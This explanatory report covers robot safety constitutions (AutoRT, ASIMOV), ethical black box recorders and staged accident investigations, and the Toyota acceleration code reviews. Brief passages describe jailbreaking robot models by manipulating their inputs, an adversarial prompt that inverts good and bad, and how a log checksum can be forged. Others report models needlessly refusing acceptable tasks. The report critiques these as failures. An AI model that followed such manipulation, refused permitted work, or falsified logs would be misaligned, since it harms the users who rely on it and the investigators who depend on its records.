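Programmers of earlier laboratory robots had to reduce "harm" to numbers, but a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can work with a rule written in ordinary language. An engineer puts the rule "do not injure a human being" at the top of the model's instructions, adds a description of a scene, and asks which tasks are acceptable. The engineer doesn't have to program the connection between knives and wounds, because the training text contains so much about them. A vision-language model accepts images as well as text, so it can also apply the rule to a picture from the robot's camera.

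Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls such a list of rules a robot constitution. In 2009 roboticists explained why they could not build in Asimov's laws: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) quote this remark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* and argue that language models have removed the obstacle. But a rule in a prompt only makes some answers more likely than others. Nobody can prove that the model will follow the rule, whereas Dennis and colleagues proved that their small hand-written programs would follow theirs.

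### The rules in AutoRT

Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, described a system that sent robots around four office buildings to collect training data. Each robot had a wheeled base, a camera and one arm, and nobody gave it a list of tasks. The system worked in five steps:

1. The robot drove to a place with objects it might handle.
2. A vision-language model described the camera image and named five objects, such as a sponge and a napkin.
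3. A language model received the description along with the constitution, and proposed tasks.
4. A second prompt, also containing the constitution, asked a language model to check each task. The model either assigned the task to a method of control or rejected it with a reason.
5. The system picked one of the accepted tasks at random, and the robot attempted it.

The robots could be controlled by a scripted program for picking things up, a learned model called RT-2, or a remote human operator.

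The constitution had nine rules. The first three were Asimov's laws with two changes:

| Priority | Asimov | AutoRT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do not injure a human, or let one come to harm through inaction | Do not injure a human |
| 2 | Obey humans | Protect yourself |
| 3 | Protect yourself | Obey humans |

Ahn and colleagues removed the clause about inaction because their robots had limited ability to act. They moved self-protection above obedience because people were more likely to endanger the robots with a careless request than the other way round. Under this version of the laws, Speedy would have refused to go near the selenium pool and would have had no duty to rescue Powell.

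The other six rules were more concrete. Three banned tasks involving living things, sharp objects or electrical objects. Two covered the robot's physical limits, saying it should not lift anything heavier than a book or attempt a task that needs two arms. The last required it to follow a human's command if there was one. When the system proposed cutting paper with scissors, the check with the constitution rejected the task under the rule on sharp objects, while a check without the constitution passed it to a human operator.

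These rules governed the choice of task, and the team relied on conventional limits to control the arm's movement. A robot paused if the force on its joints passed a threshold, and anyone nearby could press a physical emergency stop. At least one person had to keep every robot in sight unless the team had fenced off the work area. Staff removed dangerous objects beforehand, and operators checked a proposed task before demonstrating it.

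### What the AutoRT trials found

Over seven months, 53 robots made about 77,000 attempts at tasks, with more than 20 running at busy times. One person usually supervised three to five of them. The attempts tested the rules less than their number suggests, because the scripted program, which could only pick things up, made about 95 per cent of them. It succeeded 21 per cent of the time, while RT-2 succeeded in under 5 per cent of its 936 attempts.

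A smaller sample is more informative about the constitution. Ahn and colleagues examined 259 tasks that the system had proposed in 64 scenes, and judged 228 of them, or 88 per cent, safe and feasible. After the language model's check, 214 tasks remained, of which 200, or 93 per cent, were acceptable. The check had caught only 17 of the 31 unsuitable tasks and, by subtraction, had also rejected 28 acceptable ones. The 14 unsuitable tasks that got through were all meant for human operators, who refused them.

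The team then set up five scenes with people, sharp items and lifelike toy animals, and removed the constitution from one or both prompts. The table gives the share of tasks that were safe and feasible:

| Check on proposed tasks | Proposals from a prompt asking for unsafe tasks | Proposals from a prompt without rules | Proposals from a prompt with the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 18% | 70% |
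| Without rules | 26% | 15% | 67% |
| With the constitution | 87% | 57% | 83% |

Checking tasks had almost no effect here without the written rules, which made a large difference. But even with the constitution in both prompts, 5 of the 30 tasks that passed the check were unsuitable. Ahn and colleagues conclude that putting rules in a prompt does not guarantee that the model will follow them, and that some human supervision is still necessary.

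### How the ASIMOV benchmark was built

Nine hand-written rules may be enough for an office where staff have already removed the knives, but homes and hospitals contain many more hazards. Sermanet and colleagues, some of whom had worked on AutoRT, therefore had AI models write rules from examples. They also built a benchmark called ASIMOV, a fixed set of test questions, to compare the results. It covers what they call semantic safety, which concerns common-sense hazards too numerous to list, such as putting a soft toy on a hot stove or serving peanuts to someone with an allergy.

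Some questions are based on images from videos that robots and people with head-mounted cameras recorded during everyday tasks. The team used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model to suggest a change that would make each scene riskier, and an image generator to draw it. They then used Gemini to write several contexts for the new picture, with good and bad instructions for each. One edit put a chainsaw on a table. An instruction to pick it up may suit a demolition robot but not a robot butler clearing the dishes.

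A model can often guess such answers from the text alone, so the researchers also collected 59 images by hand for which the text is not enough. For example, whether "place finger under this" is a bad idea depends entirely on the picture.

A second set came from injury reports. A US surveillance system collects short notes from about 100 hospital emergency departments, and the team used 338,265 cases from 2023. Gemini turned these notes into scenes told by the injured person or a bystander. In one, a man is slicing carrots on a mandoline, and the model must judge the instruction to forget the guard. A third set contains dilemmas, many from science fiction, including an AI ordered to make as many paper clips as possible.

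The collection has almost three million instructions, most of them training material that Gemini generated. The validation sets, which the team kept apart for scoring, have 2,273 instructions, and people labelled 1,140 of those as desirable or undesirable.

### Generating and amending the rules

While writing the questions about images, Gemini also wrote rules to prevent the bad outcomes. For the chainsaw picture, it wrote "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". The team tried several ways of turning thousands of such rules into a constitution: picking some at random, having a model summarise them by theme, or considering them one at a time and adding a rule only if it was new and did not conflict with those already chosen.

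Most rules fail in some unusual case, so the researchers automated the search for such cases. A language model invents a situation in which following the rule would be wrong, then amends the rule to deal with it. It repeats this until it finds no more problems or reaches a set number of rounds.

Asimov's First Law illustrates the effect of amendment. Under the original law, a robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. A robot surgeon that followed the first half strictly would refuse to perform a life-saving operation, because it would have to cut the patient. The amendment adds an exception to the ban, beginning "unless this", and changes the robot's duty to minimising harm. The surgeon can now operate, but it must weigh one harm against another, which Asimov's absolute wording did not require in this case. The amended rule doesn't specify how to do so.

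### Scores with and without a constitution

To score a constitution, the researchers put it in Gemini's prompt and asked whether each instruction violated it. The score, which they call alignment, is the share of answers that matched the human labels. Guessing would score about 50 per cent. To test Gemini without a constitution, they asked whether each instruction was undesirable. They acknowledge that this question is vaguer, which puts the model without rules at a disadvantage.

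They also ran an "adversary" version, in which the prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to follow its constitution strictly. The aim was to find out how much guidance came from the rules and how much from the model's own training. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
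| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's laws after ten rounds of amendment | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 rules after five rounds | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 32 rules from science fiction after two rounds | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 generated rules after ten rounds | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

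The paper's headline figure of 84.3 per cent is the average in the last row of the table. It is not comparable with the model's 83.6 per cent without rules, which is a normal-mode result. In normal mode, the best generated constitution in the table raised agreement by about four percentage points. Asimov's laws raised it by 1.5 points, a difference that could be due to chance with so few human labels. The team tested 339 constitutions, so luck probably raised the top score a little.

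Asimov's laws did worse after amendment in both modes, while the generated rules improved a great deal. The laws may have done worse because each exception gives the model more to interpret, but the researchers did not establish this. Amending rules therefore does not reliably improve them, and each new version needs testing.

The same rules also affected models differently. On the injury questions alone, Asimov's laws lowered Gemini's score from 89.7 to 87.6 per cent but raised OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo's from 90.6 to 92.0 per cent. A regulator who approved a constitution based on tests with one model would have to test it again if the model changed.

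### Whether longer constitutions help

Longer constitutions helped mainly in the adversary test. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of a rule against leaving a fenced area. A model can apply that rule without judging what is good or bad, whereas "do no harm" gives little guidance once the model has been told to reverse the two. But their test is easier to withstand than a real attack, because the prompt orders the model to obey its constitution, which an attacker is unlikely to do.

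In normal use, longer constitutions helped much less. The three words "do no harm" scored 86.3 per cent, more than Asimov's laws and only 1.4 points below the constitution of almost 300,000 characters. A two-line constitution about what a good person would do, amended once, scored 88.8 per cent, more than either. A short reminder seems to be enough for a model that already has reasonable judgement.

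Results depended on the content of the rules as well as their length. In sets of about 12,000 characters, 128 rules picked at random averaged 77.9 per cent, while 128 rules that the team had merged to remove overlaps averaged 74.5 per cent.

The longest constitution is about 50,000 words long. A robot whose model has to process all of it before each decision will respond slowly. The researchers also want people to review a constitution before using it, and few reviewers would notice a bad exception in a text that long. The 32 amended rules from science fiction look like a better compromise, since they scored only two points lower on average and are about a twenty-fourth as long.

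### Newer models and harder tests

Google DeepMind has since extended the benchmark. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, presented ASIMOV-2.0 in September 2025. Some of its questions test whether a model knows that a box may be too heavy to lift, or that nobody should hand a hot cup of coffee to a child. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the new version covers more kinds of injury and adds generated videos and questions about a particular robot's physical limits.

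These questions proved much harder. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying autonomous robots, reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 each broke at least 30 per cent of the constraints when they had to consider the robot's limits, physics and images together. These were leading models in 2025, but the labs have since replaced them. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) also found a gap between performance on text and on other kinds of input, which matters for a robot that relies on cameras.

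Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2 on 30 July 2026. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, present it as a model for understanding video and coordinating robots' tasks. The model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), describes it as a vision-language model based on Gemini 3.5 Flash that outputs text. The company also released another test with it, ASIMOV-Agentic, which is closer to a robot's work than a yes-or-no question about a picture. The test covers whether the model refuses unsafe commands, reports that a task is impossible, or asks a human for help, according to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*.

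Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed on 10 November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces it as a vision-language-action model, which interprets images and words and produces a robot's movements. People can sometimes get around a robot's written rules by manipulating the instructions or information that its model receives. A further benchmark released the same day, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, measures resistance to such attempts. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), Google reported 99.5 per cent resistance for its Gemini 4 Argon model. That is a strong result, but about one attempt in 200 still succeeded, and an attacker can try more than once.

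### From a correct judgement to a safe movement

A benchmark that tests a model's judgements can show that the model is dangerous before anyone connects it to a robot. This is useful because researchers can't safely test a real robot by telling it to swing a chainsaw near a child. A bad score is a strong reason to keep a model away from people, but doing well on the benchmark is weaker evidence that the robot is safe.

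One reason is that the question often includes information a robot would have to gather for itself. In an example from the first ASIMOV benchmark, the text mentions a young child watching a recycling robot, and the question is about an instruction to ignore the child and crush the trash. A robot in a park would have to notice the child, perhaps from behind, and keep checking while its arm moved.

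The arm may also fail to do what the model approved. RT-2's low success rate in AutoRT shows that in 2024 a robot's movements could still differ greatly from its instructions. A model could correctly approve the task of moving a cup as harmless, for example, and the arm could still hurt someone by knocking the cup onto their foot.

The alignment score also counts every mistake equally. In a live demonstration by Sermanet and colleagues, a model watching a video call correctly allowed a knife to be used on a banana and objected to its use on a hand. In another run it refused to cut the banana because it was following a rule to protect fragile items. That refusal is much less serious than approving a cut to the hand, which would cause an injury, yet each mistake would lower the score by the same amount. Researchers should therefore report dangerous approvals separately from needless refusals,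 as Ahn and colleagues partly did by counting how many unsuitable tasks their check caught.

To act on the judgement, Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate "safety brain" that checks every command before it reaches the robot's body. They did not build the full system, but they tested the check on seven dangerous driving commands, such as ignoring a stop sign. Gemini caught five without a constitution and all seven with the best generated one. Seven cases are too few to estimate how often the check would fail on the road.

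Google DeepMind's newer models still depend on conventional protection. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes several layers, from reasoning about hazards to systems that avoid collisions. The Next Web reports that ER 2 halts when it detects a person nearby and resumes when the area is clear. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A factory would still need a certified scanner or a fence. The *ARC* proposal adds that testing the model cannot settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. The point is sound, though it also helps the case for the proposal's own certification scheme, which is meant to fill that gap.

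### Who chooses the rules

Sermanet and colleagues don't recommend one constitution for every robot. A factory might want its robots to freeze whenever a person approaches, while a hospital needs robots that can work beside patients. One generated rule, which told the robot not to touch door handles without adult supervision, would be absurd in most offices but might suit a care home.

Other rules raise moral disagreements. In the live demonstration, the model objected to cutting an egg because its constitution protected living things. The researchers regard this as a moral judgement on which people differ, not simply an error.

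The developer currently makes most of the choices. A Google model generated the hazard scenarios and the rules, starting from videos that Google researchers had gathered and, for the injury questions, from American hospital reports. Human labels then determined which constitutions scored well. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that people could vote on such labels, provided the voters represent those who will live or work with the robot. They left that larger survey to whoever deploys a constitution.

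This gives a robot's buyer considerable power. Anyone who can read English can inspect the rules and add or delete a line, which is an advantage over learned weights. But a company could also remove an inconvenient rule as easily as Vanderelst and Winfield turned their helpful robot into an aggressive one. The researchers suggest regularly comparing a digital fingerprint of the robot's constitution with that of an official copy on a trusted server. This would expose unauthorised changes, but somebody would still have to decide who may approve the official copy and whether patients or workers have a say in it.

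## The ethical black box: recording what a robot did

An official copy of a robot's constitution would show which rules the robot was meant to follow, but after an accident an investigator also needs to know what the robot sensed and did. *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), by Alan Winfield and the Oxford computer scientist Marina Jirotka, proposed a recorder that, like an aircraft's flight data recorder, would continuously store sensor readings and data on the robot's internal state. Five months earlier, the European Parliament had called for a black box in advanced robots but had not provided a design.

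### The case for a recorder

Winfield and Jirotka argue that a recorder is critical to finding out why a robot caused an accident, and therefore to deciding who was responsible. They also think the public is unlikely to trust robots without one. UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* adds that the law should require recorders in all robots and some AI systems. The inventors call the box "ethical" only because they think it would be unethical to do without one.

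In the 2017 blog post *The case for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield wrote that without such a device it would be "impossible to properly investigate robot accidents". That is too strong for factory robots. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) cites a Finnish study of 25 severe accidents between 1989 and 2006, before anyone proposed an ethical black box. The study still identified recurring causes, such as poor guarding and workers dealing with faults inside a robot's reach. Winfield's claim is more convincing for a robot in a private home, where the only witness may be unconscious or confused.

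The comparison with aviation covers the investigation as well as the recorder. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues, in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*, write that the recorder improves safety through its place in "a social process of investigation", in which people also question witnesses and experts. Aviation keeps this process separate from any attempt to assign blame. Investigators of major air accidents may use what they collect only to improve safety, so pilots and mechanics can speak openly.

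Winfield and Jirotka want their recorder to serve accountability as well as safety, and these aims can conflict. A manufacturer that expects its logs to be used in court has a reason to record as little as the rules allow, but an injured person may have no evidence except those logs. One compromise would be to let courts use the robot's log while protecting what witnesses tell safety investigators.

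### What the draft standard records

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a first draft of a standard that anyone may use for free. It covers social robots, which are designed to interact with people. Data may flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect what the robot does. The recorder can be software inside the robot's controller or a separate program connected over a network.

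The recorder holds three types of record:

1. **Meta data.** A single record gives the robot's name and manufacturer, and the name and contact details of a responsible person. This would do some of the work of the register that the British group suggested in 2010.
2. **Data data.** Another single record describes what is in the store, including the number of records and the dates of the oldest and newest.
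3. **Robot data.** All the other records contain the robot's action history.

Each record starts with its size, date and time, and ends with a checksum, a short code that the recorder calculates from the contents. The main fields in the robot data are:

| Label | Contents |
|---|---|
| actD | Position that the controller commanded for a joint or wheel |
| actV | Position that the joint or wheel actually reached |
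| irSe, tchS | Readings from infrared and touch sensors |
| camF, micI | A camera image, a sound clip |
| txtC, txtR | A user's command and the robot's reply, as text |
| decC | A four-digit code for the robot's decision, with a reason in words |

The two position fields help an investigator separate a mechanical fault from a bad command. If the controller commanded an elbow to move to 90 degrees and it stopped at 40, something blocked it or the motor failed. If the elbow reached 90 degrees and hit someone, the investigator should look at why the controller commanded that movement.

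In an example from the draft, a small wheeled robot has eight infrared sensors. Six read 0.05, but two neighbouring ones read 0.23 and 0.15. The decision field contains the code 0020 and the words "obstacle detected", which here means the robot is turning left to avoid something on its right. An investigator could check that decision against the sensor readings without seeing any source code.

The recorder can hold a fixed number of records. When it is full, each new record overwrites the oldest, so it always holds the most recent period. By default, it might save motor positions and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and a camera image every ten. It saves a user's commands whenever they occur.

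### How much storage a recorder needs

The draft gives no estimate of storage, so the following calculation is an original illustration with assumed figures. A robot with 25 joints produces fifty joint values, because each joint has a commanded and an actual position. In the draft's format a value takes 16 bytes, four for the label and twelve for the joint's number and position. At ten readings a second, the joints need:

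50 × 16 bytes × 10 × 3,600 seconds = 28.8 MB an hour

Suppose the robot also saves one compressed camera image of 50 kB every second. The draft stores images in hexadecimal, which uses two characters for each byte and so doubles the size to 100 kB:

100 kB × 3,600 seconds = 360 MB an hour

Dates, times and checksums would add only about 3 MB an hour, which the table ignores.

| What the robot records | MB an hour | Hours in a 32 GB store |
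|---|---|---|
| Joint values only, ten times a second | 28.8 | 1,111 |
| Joint values and one image a second | 388.8 | 82 |
| Joint values and 30 images a second | 10,829 | 3 |
| Both at the draft's default rates | 37.4 | 855 |

At one image a second, images take up 93 per cent of the space, and the store holds about three and a half days of data, compared with 46 days for joint values alone. The camera images in one of the draft's examples are much larger, at 307 kB each, and would fill the store in about 14 hours. Saving them as ordinary image files instead of hexadecimal would almost double that time.

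A 32 GB memory card is cheap, but a company that copied the logs of a thousand robots working ten hours a day would have to store almost 4,000 GB daily, nearly all of it pictures. Pictures are also the main threat to privacy, because they reveal far more about a household than data such as a robot's joint angles.

### Gaps in the draft

The decision field is optional, as are the fields for sensors, cameras and joints. Besides the standard opening, the only required fields in the robot data are the time on the robot's own clock and the checksum. A manufacturer could therefore comply with a log that shows only when the robot was running. The standard could instead require a field whenever a robot has the corresponding part, so that a robot without a camera would not have to save pictures. It could also require the decision field for every robot that chooses its own actions.

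The default recording rate may also be too low. A robot arm can swing, hit someone and stop within two seconds, leaving no trace in the saved positions. Flight recorders take readings several times a second. Joint values take up so little space, even at ten readings a second, that there is no good reason to save them less often.

The recorder can also overwrite the evidence if nobody notices the accident or stops the robot. If it stores 82 hours of data, the relevant records will be gone by the time a family complains five days later. A standard could require a button or automatic trigger that locks the current contents. Winfield (2022) acknowledged that *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* was incomplete and covered only the data and their format.

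The draft also breaks its own one-way rule. One benefit it lists is that a robot could use the recorder to answer a user who asks "Why did you just do that?" The draft concedes in a footnote that the robot's control system would have to read the recorder, which "violate[s] the principle of the EBB's passivity". A robot that can read its log may also act on it, so an error in the log could affect its behaviour. Engineers could avoid this by giving the robot a second, ordinary log for explanations and keeping the recorder for investigators.

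### Tampering with the log

The draft defines the recorder as a system for "securely recording" data, but its checksum does not protect the log against deliberate changes. The draft calls for a 64-bit non-cryptographic hash without specifying which one, and allots the checksum only eight hexadecimal characters, which hold 32 bits. The checksum reveals accidental damage because a changed record no longer matches it, but anyone who edits a record can calculate a new checksum to match. In the wheeled robot example, an operator could change the reading from 0.23 to 0.05, delete "obstacle detected" and recalculate the checksum, and the record would still pass every check.

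A cryptographic hash makes a robot's log harder to falsify if each record includes the hash of the record before it. Changing one record changes its hash, which no longer matches the copy in the next record, so a forger has to recalculate the rest of the chain. *Traceable World State* (2026), which describes a replayable log for robots, calls its own chain "tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof". An attacker who controls the whole log can still calculate a new, consistent chain. To detect that, somebody else must hold a copy of a recent hash, or the recorder must sign the log with a key that the attacker lacks.

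For a care robot, the recorder could send its latest hash to an independent body every few minutes. The hash is a short string that reveals nothing about the household, so this would use almost no storage and have almost no effect on privacy. It would not prevent a manufacturer from recording false readings in the first place. The prototype in *Traceable World State* also does not yet handle recovery when something interrupts the last write. This matters for accidents, because a robot may lose power during that write as it falls.

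### Staged accidents

In 2019, Winfield, Jirotka and others began RoboTIPS, a five-year project to find out whether investigators could use such a log. They first worked through a fictional case on paper. Rose, an elderly woman with a care robot, falls while standing on a chair to reach a cupboard. The robot fails to raise the alarm, and a neighbour finds her later. Rose remembers nothing after the fall, the neighbour did not notice the robot, and a paramedic saw it wandering aimlessly.

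In this story, the log shows that the robot had repeatedly lost its connection to the hub that linked it with sensors around the flat. It had asked aloud for help with the connection, but Rose had probably not understood. The log also shows faulty readings from the robot's own sensors. A cleaner said she regularly wiped the robot down with disinfectant, which may explain the faults. The investigators conclude that the robot did not cause the fall, and recommend that it report lost connections to an engineer through a backup channel. Winfield and colleagues invented both the accident and the log, so the case illustrates the method but does not test it.

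*Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (Webb, Dumitru and colleagues, 2021) describes an online role-play, held during the Covid lockdowns, in which volunteers played witnesses to a version of Rose's accident. In April 2022 the project staged the accident in Bristol with Pepper, a humanoid robot on wheels. Five colleagues played the human parts, and Rose became Ross because all five were men. Only the man playing Ross knew the full plot. Two investigators who had not seen the accident inspected the room, questioned the witnesses and read the robot's log. According to Winfield, they correctly worked out what the robot had done, although the testimony was "not always reliable".

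A full exercise with new volunteers followed in July 2022, and RoboTIPS (2025) reports that its investigators also succeeded. In June 2023 the team moved to Oxford to stage a case about a girl whose attachment to a toy robot dog had become addictive and stressful, partly because a software virus had changed the toy's behaviour. For ethical reasons, nobody acted out the harm to the girl. The investigators traced the misbehaviour by combining witness statements with the recorder's data.

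### The exoskeleton investigation

The third scenario, in February 2024, had two accidents and a dispute about the facts. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a warehouse worker, Paul, who wears a powered frame that helps his arms lift boxes. Paul and his co-worker Mike argue and scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Paul then ignores advice to take a break and keeps lifting unsupervised. A box falls on his face, and colleagues find him unconscious.

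Volunteers played Paul, Mike, a second supervisor, a senior manager and a paramedic, improvising their lines. An expert on the exoskeleton represented its manufacturer. Carl Macrae, an authority on accidents in aviation and healthcare, was the lead investigator. He led all three main exercises, according to *New paper* (Winfield, 2024). The recorder saved twelve values once a second, including muscle signals, the decisions to move each elbow, and the elbows' position, torque and temperature.

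| Question | What witnesses said | What the log added | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Paul push Mike? | Mike said Paul used the exoskeleton's strength to push him. Paul denied it. | No arm movement during the scuffle, but the muscle signals were missing. | Unresolved |
| Why did the box fall on Paul? | Paul said the exoskeleton stopped responding. The manager suspected that he was upset and made a wrong movement. | Every value dropped to zero. | The exoskeleton lost power |

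The muscle signals were missing because of an unplanned fault. They might have shown whether Paul tensed his arms to push. Elbow positions alone could not show whether he pushed, since a person can shove someone with a shoulder or with arms already straight.

For the second accident, the log supported Paul's account against the manager's. Winfield and colleagues call the log "clear and unambiguous evidence of the power loss", but they note that a row of zeros could also mean a broken recorder. The investigators therefore recommended a regular "heartbeat" record to confirm that the robot is on and working. It was still reasonable to conclude that the power had failed, because the paramedic had found Paul's arm stuck in a stiff exoskeleton, which fits a loss of power better than a faulty recorder. The investigators also recommended a design that cannot freeze under a load when the power fails.

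The investigators found the muscle and control data hard to understand and asked for software that could plot or replay them. They also thought they should have read the log before the interviews so they could ask more precise questions. But they warned that logs can be persuasive and misleading, because they record only part of what happened.

These exercises show that people who do not know the plot can use a log to reconstruct an accident, but not how much the log helps, because no second team investigated the same accident without it. The project team also chose the faults, and a complete loss of power is among the easiest to see in a log. A harder test would give several teams the same witnesses, show the log to only half the teams, and include an error in the robot's perception.

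### A standard for transparency

The draft recorder specifies data, while a separate standard covers how much different people should be able to find out about a machine. According to UWE Bristol's *Responsible robots*, Winfield led the development of this standard, IEEE 7001-2021, on the transparency of autonomous systems. It belongs to the IEEE, a professional society of engineers, and sets out testable levels of transparency for different groups, including users and accident investigators. For example, Rose would want a short spoken answer, while an investigator would want the sensor readings from the minutes before her fall.

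A recorder is an obvious way to give investigators what they need. For a buyer, a testable level of transparency is more useful than a promise to be transparent. The standard is voluntary, but a hospital could write the level it wants into a contract. In *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*, Winfield and Jirotka (2018) proposed a roadmap linking ethics with standards and regulation.

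### Recorders for robots that run on learned models

The decision codes in the 2022 draft suit a robot whose programmers can list its possible decisions, such as "turn left" or "stop", but a vision-language-action model such as Gemini Robotics 2.5 may never choose from such a list. It would also be hard to rerun the model from the recorded data, because the draft has no dedicated field for the version of the learned weights, and a compressed picture saved every ten seconds may leave out the image that caused an error.

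*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) calls for a verifiable, time-stamped link between an AI system's behaviour and the version and settings that produced it. Suppose a delivery robot's detector gives a pedestrian a score of 0.31 on Monday and the company updates the model on Tuesday. If the new version gives the same image a score of 0.62, an investigator who tests it will wrongly conclude that the robot recognised the pedestrian. Outside investigators also often need the provider's voluntary cooperation to get the records.

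The cause of a mistake may lie further back, in the robot's training data. *RoboLineage* (2026) describes a system that lets a team trace a saved version of a robot's model to the robot, task and recordings it came from. The system keeps the observations that explain a mistake, and failures from which the robot recovered, which an overall success rate would not show. If a robot drops wet glasses, engineers could check whether its training recordings included any.

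Some robots use a language model to plan, and researchers are designing logs for language models that act as software agents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends recording all of a model's inputs and outputs, including the reasoning it writes before acting. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that nobody can in general reconstruct an agent's reasons from snapshots of its state, so the system must record its aims, observations and inferences at the time. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for software agents, seals each run so that people can replay it later or compare it with another. For a robot, replay can repeat what the software did with its inputs, but not the physical events around it, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb.

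Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues, in *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour*, advise investigators not to accept a robot's account of its behaviour without checking it. They worry that a judge who knows little about AI will trust the robot more than a human witness. British courts also presume that a computer was working properly unless someone challenges this, and hiring an expert to do so is expensive. It is better to test the robot's account against the rest of the log. If a robot reports that it slowed down for a pedestrian but its logged wheel speeds stayed constant, the account is wrong.

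*AUDITA* (2026) goes beyond recording and tries to work out how much each of several autonomous systems contributed to an accident. This would help when a delivery robot and an automatic lift, made by different companies, together injure somebody. The paper presents its record as a successor to the ethical black box, for use in blame-free safety investigations as well as for liability and insurance. Using one record for both purposes removes the separation that aviation relies on, so companies may need some other reason to record their mistakes fully.

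### Privacy

The records that help an investigator most are often the most intrusive. According to The Next Web (2022), the RoboTIPS recorder can store whatever a robot acts on, including speech, images and brain activity. A care robot would record visitors and cleaners who never agreed to this. In the draft, the recorder stores its records as text with no specified encryption, so anyone who copied them could read them. In 2017, Charisi and colleagues listed privacy among the questions that the proposal left open, along with what to record and for how long.

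Overwriting limits how much the recorder holds, but even 82 hours would cover a family's entire weekend. Designers could instead keep joint values for weeks and save pictures only around a knock, a fall or an emergency stop. This would remove most of the footage, but the robot would have to notice that something had gone wrong. Rose's robot did not detect her fall, so it would not have saved the pictures.

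Another answer is to control who can open the log. The recorder could encrypt it so that opening it requires keys from both the owner and an independent investigator, unless the owner is dead or unconscious. But encryption does not determine what the police may demand. Salvini and colleagues recall that Apple refused to unlock a killer's iPhone after a mass shooting in 2015, and that Amazon resisted handing over data from a murder suspect's Echo speaker in 2017. A household robot would hold far more data than a speaker. Only a law could restrict the use of its log to accident investigations, as aviation rules do for crash evidence.

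Recording may also benefit the person being recorded. In the warehouse exercise, Paul's manager thought Paul had caused his own injury, but the log showed that he had not. Salvini and colleagues cite a survey about self-driving vehicles in which 73 per cent of respondents expected a ban on driving software that could not produce a record of a collision. Workers have more reason to be wary when their employer owns the recorder, because data like Paul's could also show a manager how many boxes a worker lifts in an hour.

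## Opening the code after an accident: the Toyota cases

Investigators of the staged warehouse accident in 2024 worked from a log of what the exoskeleton had done. Nobody had such a log in the dispute over unintended acceleration in Toyota cars, but two teams read the source code. A NASA team worked for the road safety regulator, and the other team worked for people who were suing Toyota. The teams studied much of the same program and reached different conclusions, so their work is a good test of how much access to code can settle.

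### Why anyone suspected the software

Toyota gave the Camry an electronic throttle in the 2002 model year. In older cars, a mechanical linkage connected the accelerator pedal to the throttle valve, which controls the engine's power by regulating its air intake. In the new system, sensors measure the pedal's position, a computer calculates how far the valve should open, and a motor moves it. A software fault could, in principle, hold the throttle open after the driver released the pedal.

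According to NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011), the regulator, NHTSA, received 426,911 complaints about all makes of vehicle between 2000 and 2010. Reviewers classed 9,698 of them as unintended acceleration, including 3,054 about Toyotas. But complaints rose after publicity about the problem, and they did not rise consistently when Toyota introduced the electronic throttle. Other explanations included floor mats that trapped the pedal, pedals that stuck, and drivers who pressed the accelerator by mistake.

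### NASA's four months with the code

NASA reported "unrestricted access" to the throttle system's design and source code. According to its appendix on software, *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*, the engineers worked from mid-April to mid-August 2010 in a Toyota building in California and later also at a law firm's offices. They had agreed not to take any code or design documents away. Toyota supplied the computers, rough machine translations from Japanese, and experts who flew in to answer questions. Because time was limited, the team concentrated on the four-cylinder 2005 Camry.

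The engineers ran several programs that search code for common mistakes and used model checking on the parts most likely to cause acceleration. They also simulated the throttle control and compared the results with real cars. They were looking for a fault that could open the throttle without leaving an error code, because in most of the complaints mechanics had found nothing wrong with the car.

They identified two theoretical possibilities. Two electrical faults in the pedal sensors could together imitate a driver pressing the accelerator, but only if their resistances and timing were exactly right. One pedal from a complainant's car contained a tin whisker, a hair-like growth of metal, which had caused one such fault. The other possibility was that software in the main processor could open the throttle by itself without the monitoring system detecting it. NASA examined more than 280,000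 lines of code for a way this could happen and found none.

NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings that drivers described, but added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". Toyota interpreted this more favourably, with an executive hoping, in a statement quoted by WardsAuto, that the study would end "unsupported speculation" about a system designed to ensure that such acceleration "cannot occur".

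### The Bookout crash and a longer review

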